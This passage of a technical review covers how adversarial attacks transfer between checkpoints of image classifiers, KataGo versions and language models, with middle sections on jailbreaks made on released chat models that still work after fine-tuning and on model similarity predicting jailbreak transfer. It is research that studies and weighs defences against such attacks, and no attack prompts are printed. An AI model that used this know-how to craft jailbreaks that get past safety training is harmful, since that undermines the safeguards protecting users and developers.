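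Flatness is only a partial explanation. Weight averaging is also meant to find flat solutions, yet on CIFAR-10 it did ten points worse than SGD's best checkpoint. Sharpness also describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, while an attack changes the input. The two are related because the first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so changing either has a similar effect on later layers.

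Miller and Vosoughi measured the gradient alignment between source and target and the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Alignment jumped after epoch 30, when transfer improved. In many cases it then stayed high while transfer got worse, so misalignment at the clean image can't explain why late checkpoints transfer worse. Curvature was low around the best epoch and higher in the finished network. MobileNetV2 was the only architecture without this dip in curvature, and it also gained the least from stopping early.

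Adding momentum to the plain iterative attack carries the perturbation past small bumps in the source checkpoint's loss surface. Momentum helped more when that surface was more curved, with an average correlation of 0.86. This fits the idea that attacks on late checkpoints get caught on bumps that the target doesn't share. A regression on alignment and curvature, with a constant for each source architecture, explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy.

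Together, the two studies suggest that early checkpoints transfer well because their gradients already point in a widely shared direction and their loss surfaces are still smooth. Further training seems to destroy the smoothness.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training also makes networks smoother, and a very small amount of it can produce an excellent source model for attacks. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested this on targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target model gives one particular wrong label. These are much harder to transfer than attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

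Their sources were ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations of various sizes and released publicly. They computed each attack at $\epsilon = 16/255$ under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, choosing a random wrong label for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The columns show how often the target gave the chosen label, by the size of the perturbations in the source's training:

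| Target | None (standard training) | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer like ViT, but it learned to match images with text descriptions instead of learning ImageNet's labels. Attacks crafted on the standard source rarely controlled either model's answers.

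An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.1 is tiny. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 24, some 240 times that limit. The source model that worked best against convolutional networks was trained to resist perturbations within the 0.1 limit. Attacks from more robust sources succeeded less often against these networks.

Springer and colleagues argue that this happens because slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every ordinary network tested, whereas very robust ones ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks depend on. This resembles the trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment that Zhang and colleagues described. The trade-off reverses when the target is adversarially trained. Attacks from standard sources failed against such targets, and success rose with the robustness of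 the source.

Gubri and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks also lie in flatter regions, so Springer and colleagues' results fit either explanation. In Gubri and colleagues' comparison, slight adversarial training did far better than early stopping on ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-10. It also took four times as much computation as standard training on ImageNet and eight times as much on CIFAR-10, while SAM took only twice as much.

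All of these sources were finished networks from separate runs. An early checkpoint of an ordinary adversarial training run may be similarly robust, but it was trained briefly on large perturbations instead of to completion on tiny ones, so we can't assume it would work equally well as a surrogate.

### Attacking many checkpoints at once

Attackers can also avoid the peculiarities of one network by attacking several and averaging their gradients. They usually use different architectures, which means training or finding several models. LGV (large geometric vicinity), a method from 2022, starts with a single trained network, trains it for a few more epochs at a high learning rate, saves copies of the weights along the way, and attacks those copies.

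In Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet experiments at $\epsilon = 4/255$, LGV raised the success rate of attacks crafted on an SGD-trained ResNet-50 from 17.8% to 53.5%, and of attacks crafted on their SAM surrogate from 48.8% to 54.7%. Once LGV is in use, SAM adds only about one point, so the two methods seem to get most of their benefit from the same source, although Gubri and colleagues call them complementary.

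In 2025, Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, used the checkpoints from the original training run instead. They assume that a network first learns what the task requires, which other networks also learn, and later picks up details of its own training data. To find checkpoints from before this second phase, they compute the gap $d_t$ between training and validation accuracy for each checkpoint $t$, and turn it into an importance score:

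$$p_t = \frac{e^{-k d_t}}{\sum_s e^{-k d_s}}$$

The paper sets $k = 1$ and reports that 40 of roughly 100 checkpoints hold nearly all the importance. The gap must be in percentage points, because fractions would make the scores too similar to produce that result. Each additional point of gap therefore reduces a checkpoint's importance by 63%.

The attack drops every checkpoint whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value. It then selects from the rest in order of importance until the selected checkpoints' scores add up to 98%, which gives about 40 checkpoints. At each of ten attack steps, it computes the gradient on every selected checkpoint and averages the gradients with equal weight, regardless of score.

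Li and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet at $\epsilon = 16/255$, with four convolutional networks and four transformers as targets. The four-architecture ensemble in the table consists of a ResNet-18, an Inception v3 and two small transformers:

| Source | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four-architecture ensemble | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| LGV from a ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
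| Checkpoints of a ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Checkpoints of a small transformer | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Checkpoints of both | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Attacks crafted on checkpoints of a single convolutional network transfer very well to other convolutional networks, but less well to transformers than attacks crafted on the ensemble. Using checkpoints from different stages of training evidently doesn't replace using different architectures. Attacks crafted on the combined checkpoints of two architectures transferred best to both kinds of target.

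These success rates depend heavily on $\epsilon$. Li and colleagues' limit of 16/255 is four times Gubri and colleagues' and twice the usual one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In Gubri and colleagues' tests, LGV fooled the ImageNet targets on 24.8% of images at 2/255, 53.5% at 4/255 and 72.1% at 8/255. So the 89.1% at 16/255 can't be compared with success rates at 4/255 or used to judge how well the method works with less visible perturbations. A large limit can also hide differences between methods, because many of them approach 100%.

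The comparison with the ensemble is also uneven, since it sets 40 checkpoints against four networks, only two of them convolutional. When Li and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10 with 40 networks on each side, the checkpoints' lead shrank from 8.2 points to 1.7 (99.9% against 98.2%). They don't report the same test on ImageNet. They did try attacking only four randomly chosen checkpoints at each step, which still gave 82.1% on convolutional targets, but over ten steps this can involve many more than four checkpoints.

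Their results for LGV on CIFAR-10 look suspiciously weak. LGV reached only 62.3% at 16/255 from a ResNet-18. Miller and Vosoughi used plain attacks on a single finished ResNet18, with a smaller $\epsilon$, and made the targets misclassify about 75% of images on average. The targets and settings differ, but LGV should hardly do worse than an attack on one finished network.

Li and colleagues also don't compare their method with the single best checkpoint. Attacks crafted on Miller and Vosoughi's half-trained ResNet18 caused an average error rate of about 97% at 13/255, so the other 39 checkpoints may add little on CIFAR-10. Averaging over checkpoints probably matters more on ImageNet, where early stopping alone gained only two points in Gubri and colleagues' results.

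The selection rule explains part of the ImageNet result. Choosing checkpoints uniformly at random gave 80.8% on convolutional targets, already far above the four-architecture ensemble, and choosing them by accuracy gap raised this to 89.1%. Adding the most overfitted checkpoints made transfer worse.

This agrees with the earlier finding that late checkpoints are poor sources, but it doesn't fit the flatness explanation well. The gap between training and validation accuracy is usually smallest early in training, before the learning rate drops, and Gubri and colleagues found that sharpness is high during that period. LGV also collects its copies at a high learning rate. Perhaps such checkpoints are poor sources individually but work better together, because averaging their gradients cancels out what is specific to each one.

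Li and colleagues' surrogates don't need much data. On CIFAR-10, they trained one on 5,000 images and the targets on the other 45,000, and the attacks still succeeded 98.4% of the time. With a surrogate trained on similar images from a different collection, the rate was 98.2%.

The checkpoint attack also worked against defended targets on CIFAR-10. Each target was an ensemble of three small networks, trained with one of three methods (ADP, GAL and DVERGE) that try to give the members different weaknesses. The attack succeeded on 89.9% to 91.2% of images, compared with 89.7% for an ensemble with standard training, so the defences did not lower its success rate at this $\epsilon$. The four-architecture attack averaged 84.8% over all four ensembles. None of the targets was adversarially trained, so the results don't show that half-trained surrogates work against robust models.

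### A common benchmark

Papers on transfer attacks often use weak baselines, which makes their gains hard to compare. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs more than a hundred attacks under common settings, with $\epsilon = 16/255$. Its comparison of untargeted attacks includes LGV but omits Li and colleagues' method, half-trained surrogates, and slightly robust surrogates.

LGV averaged 58.8% over 13 targets, including five with defences. A standard momentum attack on one finished ResNet-50 averaged 38.3%, and an ensemble of four convolutional networks 66.8%. But the ensemble's four members are also among the 13 targets. Leaving them out gives a fairer comparison. The last two attacks in the table use a single finished ResNet-50. MEF searches for perturbations in flat regions of the input space, and OPS averages gradients over randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image:

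| Attack | Average, nine other targets | Average, four transformers | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 27.7% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| LGV | 44.4% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Four-network ensemble | 52.2% | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| MEF | 69.7% | 81.6% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 87.7% | 94.8% | 60.9% |

LGV outperforms a single network, but the ensemble does better still, including on transformers, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests. Newer attacks crafted on one fully trained network beat both by a wide margin, so the choice of attack can matter more than the choice of checkpoint.

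Li and colleagues combined their attack with momentum and random resizing of the image, which raised its success rate from 89.1% to 97.4% on convolutional targets and from 33.3% to 61.0% on transformers.

LGV's large gains on ordinary networks almost disappeared against the adversarially trained target, where it was only four points better than the basic momentum attack. Even the same attack without momentum scored 39.7%. The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, so most of these successes were probably images that the network gets wrong without any attack.

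### Agreement after one training step

Li and colleagues discard the earliest checkpoints because they classify too poorly. But the directions in which two networks are vulnerable can start to align almost as soon as training begins. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained two fully connected networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The networks started from independent random weights and saw the training images in different orders. At first, their attack directions were about 90° apart, as expected for random directions in 3,072 dimensions. After one training step on 128 images, the average angle was below 40°. Both networks still had 50% accuracy, no better than chance. One began to improve only at the third step and the other at the tenth.

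BenShmuel traces this to the first layer. Each neuron there has a vector of weights, one for each input value, and a training step adds an update to that vector. These updates were correlated, both within a network and between the two networks. After one step of plain SGD, they were about 73° to 76° apart on average, compared with about 89° for random vectors.

The likely reason is that each update is a weighted sum of the training images, and photographs have a lot in common, such as large areas of similar brightness. The network's input gradient is a weighted sum of the neurons' weight vectors. If one update is large enough to outweigh the random starting weights, the input gradients of both networks will lie close to the same line. The effect was stronger with Adam, whose first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small that weight's gradient is.

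None of this requires the networks to have learned anything about cats or dogs, so we can infer little from it about checkpoints from late in training. By then, thousands of updates have replaced that first step, and the gradients depend on what the network has learned. The angles also overstate how well attacks would transfer, because BenShmuel replaced every angle $a$ above 90° with $180° - a$, which counts two opposite directions as perfectly aligned. An attack in the opposite direction would make the other network more confident in the right answer, as happened with checkpoint B in the toy example.

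BenShmuel suggests that the first training steps might have lasting effects, because they could draw two networks towards similar solutions. In the supporting experiment, pairs of networks trained at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 reached similar accuracy but ended with very different angles between their attack directions. But the learning rate affects every step of training, and Gubri and colleagues' results show that changing it halfway through is enough to change how well attacks transfer.

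### What published checkpoints give an attacker

Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints along with a finished model, or release collections of trained networks for research. An attacker can use these as ready-made surrogates when targeting an unrelated model. The slightly robust source models that Springer and colleagues used were publicly available to download, and Gubri and colleagues have also released their surrogates.

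Using a half-trained model saves the attacker little work with small image classifiers, since Li and colleagues needed only a ResNet-18 and, on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training data. It would save much more with a model that takes a lot of compute to train. An attacker can also choose a good checkpoint without access to the target, by testing on other models, because Miller and Vosoughi found that the best epoch was the same for every target under nearly all their attacks. But the peak is narrow, so a developer who publishes only every twentieth epoch may leave out the best one, although averaging over many published checkpoints would partly make up for that.

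If the target is instead the unpublished final model from the same run, the latest published checkpoint is probably the best source for attacks, particularly if the learning rate was already low when the developer saved it. Late checkpoints transfer poorly to other networks because they are too specific to their own run, but here the target comes from that run too. None of the experiments on half-trained surrogates tested this case, but Zheng and colleagues' results for neighbouring epochs of adversarial training also suggest this.

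## Attacks on successive versions of Go programs and language models

The fullest test of attacks on successive versions of one model comes from the board game Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, then played every attacker against every defender. Such a full grid of results is still missing for robust image classifiers.

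### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The defender was KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. It learns by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions searched per move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

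In 2023, some of the same researchers trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs can easily beat the program. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the program's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human in KataGo's position would see the danger and capture the small group first.

Tseng and colleagues started with this attacker, $a_0$, and the KataGo network it beats, $v_0$. In round $n$, they trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the previous attacker, $a_{n-1}$, and the rest against itself. When the defender's win rate stopped rising, they froze it as $v_n$ and trained the next attacker, $a_n$, against it. Attackers could run the defender's network on any position but couldn't compute gradients through it.

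At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on. With 16 visits or more, it usually beat all older attackers too. New attackers, however, generally did well against older defenders.

The defenders may have resisted old attacks only because they kept training against them. Their training data still included games from all the previous rounds, which Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned but think probably helped. The games from each round had dropped out of the attackers' training data by the end of the next, but the attackers still beat the old defenders. Their new strategies must therefore exploit weaknesses that the old defenders already had.

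The last attacker, $a_9$, beat every defender, including $v_5$, $v_6$ and $v_8$, which had mostly withstood the attackers from their own rounds. Those three had looked more robust than they were because those attackers never found the weakness. $a_9$ also won 59% of the time at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 against $v_9$, which never trained on $a_9$'s games.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers against $v_9$ without using any of the defenders in between. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits against $v_0$, so the nine rounds made KataGo harder for attackers to beat. They also weakened its ordinary play somewhat, since $v_0$ won 66% of its games against $v_9$.

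All the attackers in these rounds used variants of the ring attack that differed in the size, shape and position of the stones. A human who can defend against one variant can almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn each one separately.

The games favor transfer because an attacker chooses its moves with a search that uses the defender's own network to predict replies. This gives even an old attacker some information about a new opponent. One of the new attackers won 81% of games against $v_9$ with this search and only 13% without it. Old attackers failed against later defenders despite this help, which makes their failure more convincing. The success of new attackers against earlier defenders is less convincing, since the search may explain part of it.

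How the compute for an attack compares with that for the defence depends on whether one counts KataGo's original training. Tseng and colleagues put the compute used to train $a_9$ at 26% of that used for $v_9$, and the compute for one new attacker at 5%. But about three quarters of the compute for $v_9$ went into KataGo's original training. The defence itself, including the attackers it trained against, added about 6,600 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), compared with about 7,300 for $a_9$ and 1,400 for the new attacker. Within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, so defending against a known attack takes little compute compared with finding one.

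### One attack on a year of KataGo checkpoints

As a separate defence, KataGo's developer has since December 2022 started a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the original ring attack. The developer publishes checkpoints throughout training, so researchers can try the same attack on many of them.

Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against checkpoints from August to December 2023. It won 65% of games against the December checkpoint at 4,096 visits. It also beat earlier checkpoints of the same architecture, going back to March, and kept working on new ones until the developer added positions from its games to the training data in February 2024. By May, its win rate had fallen to 3%. Almost a year of training had not removed this weakness, even though the training data contained examples of a closely related attack.

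Another attacker, made for the May checkpoint, then won 75% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Once again, the attack also worked on an earlier version. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games against the December checkpoint, more than the 27% won by the attacker trained on the 2023 checkpoints.

An attack can also fail on a version that has the weakness it exploits. One attacker beat the December checkpoint in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. The attacker did poorly against older checkpoints, but KataGo's developer found that they also misjudge the positions it aims for. Apparently the attacker had learned to lead only the newer network into those positions.

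### Rounds of adversarial training in language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a similar cycle on language models. They turned models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. The attack adds a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text to make the classifier mislabel it. They measured the attack's success rate only on texts that the model had classified correctly beforehand.

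Each round of adversarial training added 200 new adversarial examples, made against the current model, to a pool. The model was then trained on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some clean, and saved as a checkpoint. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved.

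Howe and colleagues ran a new attack on each checkpoint, so these figures measure robustness, not transfer between rounds. If they had tried old attacks on later checkpoints, the results would partly have reflected training on those same attacks, as in Go, because old examples stay in the training pool. This training becomes less frequent after the fourth round, when sampling starts to favour recent examples and those with a high loss. If two examples rank equally by loss and one is ten rounds older, the older one gets about 1/150 of the newer one's weight.

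The protection carried over to some other attacks. Models of all sizes resisted a version of the attack with twice as many search steps, and a weaker attack that builds its strings differently. When the string was moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, but small ones kept less. When it was moved to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. This resembles the results in Go, where defenders learned to resist the variants they had trained on but remained vulnerable to others.

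At any given model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the success rate at 2% by less than doubling the compute used for the attack. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models.

### From a released model to its fine-tuned versions

Companies that build on a released language model often fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own task. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks made on the released model still work after fine-tuning. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

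The paper's experiments used eight released chat models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets: two of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), two of programming tasks (CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol) and one of mathematics problems (GSM8K). The paper calls the released models "pretrained", but they had already received safety training.

Tan and colleagues define transfer success as the number of adversarial prompts that work on both the source and the target, divided by the total number of adversarial prompts. This is usually lower than the transfer rate, because the total includes prompts that fail on the source.

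The table shows results for one standard attack on 100 harmful requests, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions of each model. The middle column gives the results of an attack made on Llama 2 7B together with Vicuna, which is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2. The last column is for attacks made directly on the fine-tuned version:

| Released model | Attack made on the released model | Attack made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | Attack made on the fine-tuned version |
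|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 40.2% | 47.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 1.4% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 19.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 9.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 2.8% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 9.8% | 65.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6% | 21.8% | 70.2% |

Attacks made on the released model were 32% to 56% as successful as direct ones, or 39% to 79% with a second attack method. Zheng and colleagues found transfer rates above 93% between neighbouring epochs, but they used a more lenient measure. Fine-tuning evidently stops many attacks from working, but a substantial share still succeed.

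Attacks from unrelated models mostly did worse. The attack made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna hardly worked on versions of Llama 2 13B, which belongs to the same family but has different weights. DeepSeek is the exception in the table, though the comparison is slightly unfair because this attack used two sources. When Tan and colleagues used one source at a time, a model's own source consistently worked best.

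Fine-tuning alone can also weaken a model's safeguards, so some attacks may have succeeded on requests that the fine-tuned model would have answered anyway. That wouldn't explain why the choice of source matters so much, because the targets are the same for every source.

Part of the weakness does not depend on the particular source model. An attack that Tan and colleagues designed for this setting succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0% of requests when they made it on the target's own source model, and often on more than 60% when they made it on a different released model. The target's own source model still usually worked best, although attacks made on Qwen 7B did better on a fine-tuned DeepSeek than on Qwen's own fine-tuned version.

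### Do fine-tuned models inherit the weakness?

Tan and colleagues attribute the transfer to representations that the fine-tuned model inherits from the original. A language model turns a prompt into lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it computes the answer. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks changes the hidden states only a little. If a prompt works by moving them away from the region that triggers a refusal, it should often do the same in the fine-tuned model.

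To test this, they trained linear classifiers to predict from the released model's hidden states whether a prompt would work on both that model and a fine-tuned version. For Llama 2 7B, the classifiers were right at least about 75% of the time from the fifteenth layer onwards, even for a fine-tuned version they had not been trained on.

The classifiers' 75% accuracy means little unless the prompts in this experiment were more evenly split between success and failure than those in the main tests. Only 24.4% of prompts transferred from Llama 2 7B in those tests, so always predicting failure would have been right about 76% of the time. Accuracy did improve from the early layers to the later ones, which suggests that the classifiers found a real signal. But a prompt that fails on the released model also counts as a failure to transfer, so they may partly have learned to recognise prompts that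 never worked.

Tan and colleagues also tried to prevent this inheritance. Before fine-tuning, they secretly reordered neurons in the released model and rescaled parts of its attention layers without changing its answers. Across four models, the success rate of their own attack fell from 67–89% to 18–31%.

The reason given for why this works seems doubtful, because the attacker only sends text, and before fine-tuning the altered model responds to it exactly as the original does. Reordering the neurons shouldn't matter after fine-tuning either, because the same training on the same data would produce the same model with its neurons in a different order. Rescaling does affect how far each weight moves during training, so the altered models may have resisted the attack because fine-tuning changed their behaviour more.

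### Shared representations without shared weights

Similar representations might also explain transfer between models that don't share weights. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested every model on the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts, sampled ten answers to each, and had another language model score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

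They measured similarity on harmless prompts, so that refusals wouldn't affect it. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others with the closest hidden states in each model. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of all such neighbouring pairs in models A and B, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

A value of 1 means that both models always pick the same neighbours. If they share 50 out of 100 neighbours on average, the value is 50/150, or 0.33.

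Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether at least one of the other model's ten answers to it would be harmful. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similar representations seem to be sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

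This correlation could have other causes, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar. They trained a source model on a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, but on none of its answers to harmful requests. To preserve the source's safeguards, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data.

They did this for three pairs of models from different families. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that shared neighbours rose from about 44 to 59 out of 100. In the other two, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Transfer to the target improved in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new attacks made on the retrained source.

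This is better evidence than the correlation, but the training may have changed more than the models' similarity. The transfer score averages only over prompts that work well on the source. If the added refusals made the source harder to jailbreak, the prompts that still worked well on it would be those that work on most models, and the score would rise even if the source had become no more similar to the target. A useful control would be to train the source on a third model's answers, with the same refusals mixed in, and check whether transfer to the original target also improves.

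Angell and colleagues ran a control within one model family, where similarity hardly changed. That suggests a limit to how similar this kind of training can make two models, but it doesn't separate similarity from the other effects of training. The timing also doesn't fit perfectly, since similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

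If the account is right, similar representations help attacks transfer between language models, roughly as aligned gradients do between image classifiers. A fine-tuned model starts with its source's representations, so it should share most of the source's weaknesses until training changes them.

### How text and games differ from images

Text has no equivalent of a slightly changed pixel, or of the size limit $\epsilon$. An attacker replaces one token with another, and the change may be too large for the attacker to predict its effect from the gradient. The number of added tokens is also a poor guide to how different two attacks are. Howe and colleagues' models resisted a string at the end of a text but not one of similar length at the beginning.

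Success is less clear-cut for jailbreaks than for wrong labels. A chat model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt. They also found that weaker judges often count harmless answers as successes. Two studies with different judges can therefore report different amounts of transfer for the same models.

In Go, the attack is a strategy for a whole game, and it works only if the opponent's replies lead to the right position. It can also fail if the defender searches longer. Raising the number of visits from 512 to 4,096 nearly eliminated two of the attacks on $v_9$ without changing its weights. Win rates must therefore be reported with the number of visits, much as image attacks are reported with $\epsilon$.

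### Training against an attack and training on something else

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, adversarial training is designed to remove a weakness. After KataGo's developer added positions from a new attack to the training data, the attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% within months. When language models were fine-tuned on programming or mathematics, the standard attack still kept a third to a half of its strength in most cases.

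General safety training also left much of the weakness in place. When Tan and colleagues followed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, the success rate of their attack fell by only 5 to 13 percentage points. Adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Neither method trained the model on the attack itself. Howe and colleagues trained models on the attacks used against them, which cut attack success by more than 70 points in five rounds on several tasks, although their models were classifiers and much easier to test than a chat model.

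None of these studies fine-tuned an adversarially trained language model on ordinary data, so it is unclear whether protection against an attack survives fine-tuning as well as vulnerability to it does.

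## Averaging the weights of checkpoints

An attacker can compute perturbations on many checkpoints of a training run at once, and a defender can combine the same checkpoints into a more robust model. The method that takes the least compute is to average their weights, which produces a single network that takes no longer to run than any one checkpoint. A prediction ensemble has to run all of them.

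Most researchers keep a moving average and update it after every training step. Papers on the subject write $\theta$ for the current weights and $\tilde\theta$ for their average:

$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow \alpha\tilde\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

If a single weight has an average of 2.0, $\alpha = 0.9$, and training moves the weight to 3.0, the average becomes $0.9 \times 2.0 + 0.1 \times 3.0 = 2.1$. If the next step moves the weight to 1.0, the average becomes $0.9 \times 2.1 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 1.99$. In that second step, the weight drops by 2 but the average drops by only 0.11. Researchers normally continue training from $\theta$ and use the average only for testing and for the finished model.

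Weights from $k$ updates ago count towards the average in proportion to $\alpha^k$, so the average mostly reflects the last $1/(1-\alpha)$ updates. Pan uses $\alpha = 0.9995$, which means about 2,000 batches, or five epochs of CIFAR-10 at the usual 128 images per batch. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses 0.995 for every 1,024 images, or about four epochs. These averages therefore mostly combine checkpoints about as close together as the ones Zheng and colleagues found that attacks transfer between.

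### Why the averaged model resembles an ensemble

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be one of the network's outputs, such as its score for the correct class. Take checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ and give them weights $\beta_t$ that add up to 1. The averaged model has weights $\tilde\theta = \sum_t \beta_t \theta_t$. Write $\xi_t = \theta_t - \tilde\theta$ for the distance of each checkpoint from the average. If the checkpoints are close together and $f$ is smooth, then

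$$f_{\theta_t}(x) \approx f_{\tilde\theta}(x) + \xi_t \cdot \nabla_\theta f_{\tilde\theta}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi_t^\top H \xi_t$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights. A prediction ensemble with the same $\beta_t$ outputs the weighted mean of the left-hand sides:

$$\sum_t \beta_t f_{\theta_t}(x) \approx f_{\tilde\theta}(x) + \Big(\sum_t \beta_t \xi_t\Big) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_{\tilde\theta}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t\, \xi_t^\top H \xi_t$$

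The bracket is zero because $\tilde\theta$ is defined as $\sum_t \beta_t\theta_t$. The two models therefore differ only by the last term, which shrinks with the square of the distance between checkpoints.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. With an input of 1, checkpoints $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(1.2, 1.2)$ output 1 and 1.44, with a mean of 1.22. The averaged weights $(1.1, 1.1)$ output 1.21, which differs from that mean by 0.01. Checkpoints ten times further apart, $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(2.1, 2.1)$, have the same average weights but a mean output of 2.21, so the difference is 1, a hundred times larger.

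The same argument applies to input gradients. To first order, the averaged model's gradient is the mean of the checkpoints' gradients, so averaging should remove only weaknesses that the checkpoints don't share. In the toy example from the first section, checkpoints A and B are both easy to fool, but their attacks don't transfer. Their average has weights $(1, 2, 0, 0)$ and scores 1.4 on the clean input. The strongest attack lowers that by $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, to 0.2, so the average resists every allowed perturbation. The average of A and its near neighbour A′ can still be fooled, since its score falls from 2.15 to −0.55. Real checkpoints a few epochs apart seem to be more like A and A′, so averaging them should give a modest gain.

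### When the approximation fails

Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. In the example above, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both leave the input unchanged, but their average, $(0, 0)$, turns every input into zero. An ensemble of the two, which averages their outputs, would still leave the input unchanged. Networks trained from separate random starts typically differ in this way, for instance because similar neurons end up in different positions. Checkpoints from one run usually have compatible weights because they share a training history.

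The first-order terms also fail to cancel if the ensemble and the weight average use different coefficients for the checkpoints. The expansion requires a smooth function, and the common ReLU activation has a kink at zero. Inputs that put a neuron near its kink can produce a larger gap, but few inputs do so when the checkpoints are close together.

Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal signals using stored means and standard deviations. The values stored for the individual checkpoints don't suit the averaged network, so researchers usually run training images through it to measure new ones. Pan found that without this step, the difference between the robust average and the collapsed weights disappears. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, found that clean images work about as well as adversarial ones for this purpose,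 so there is no need to generate attacks.

### How much robustness averaging adds

Gowal and colleagues give the cleanest estimate of how much weight averaging improves robustness. They trained wide residual networks (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$ and tested them with AutoAttack and a second strong attack. Plain adversarial training reached 50.8% robust accuracy, and averaging added 1.41 points. When they also trained on 500,000 extra images, the baseline was 58.4% and averaging added 0.73 points. Without the extra images, TRADES, which changes the training loss, added 1.11 points.

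Both the baseline and the averaged models were the checkpoints that did best on validation images, so the benefit of averaging went beyond that of early stopping. Averaging also made early stopping easier, because the averaged model stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, while the ordinary weights peaked only briefly, just after the second drop in the learning rate.

Hwang and colleagues report larger gains. They turned to averaging because adversarial training of a prediction ensemble poses a dilemma about which model the training attack should target. If each member trains on attacks against itself, the ensemble is never trained against its own worst case. If all members train on attacks against the whole ensemble, the attacks are too weak for each individual member. The members also learn from identical examples, so they become more alike and the ensemble loses much of its benefit.

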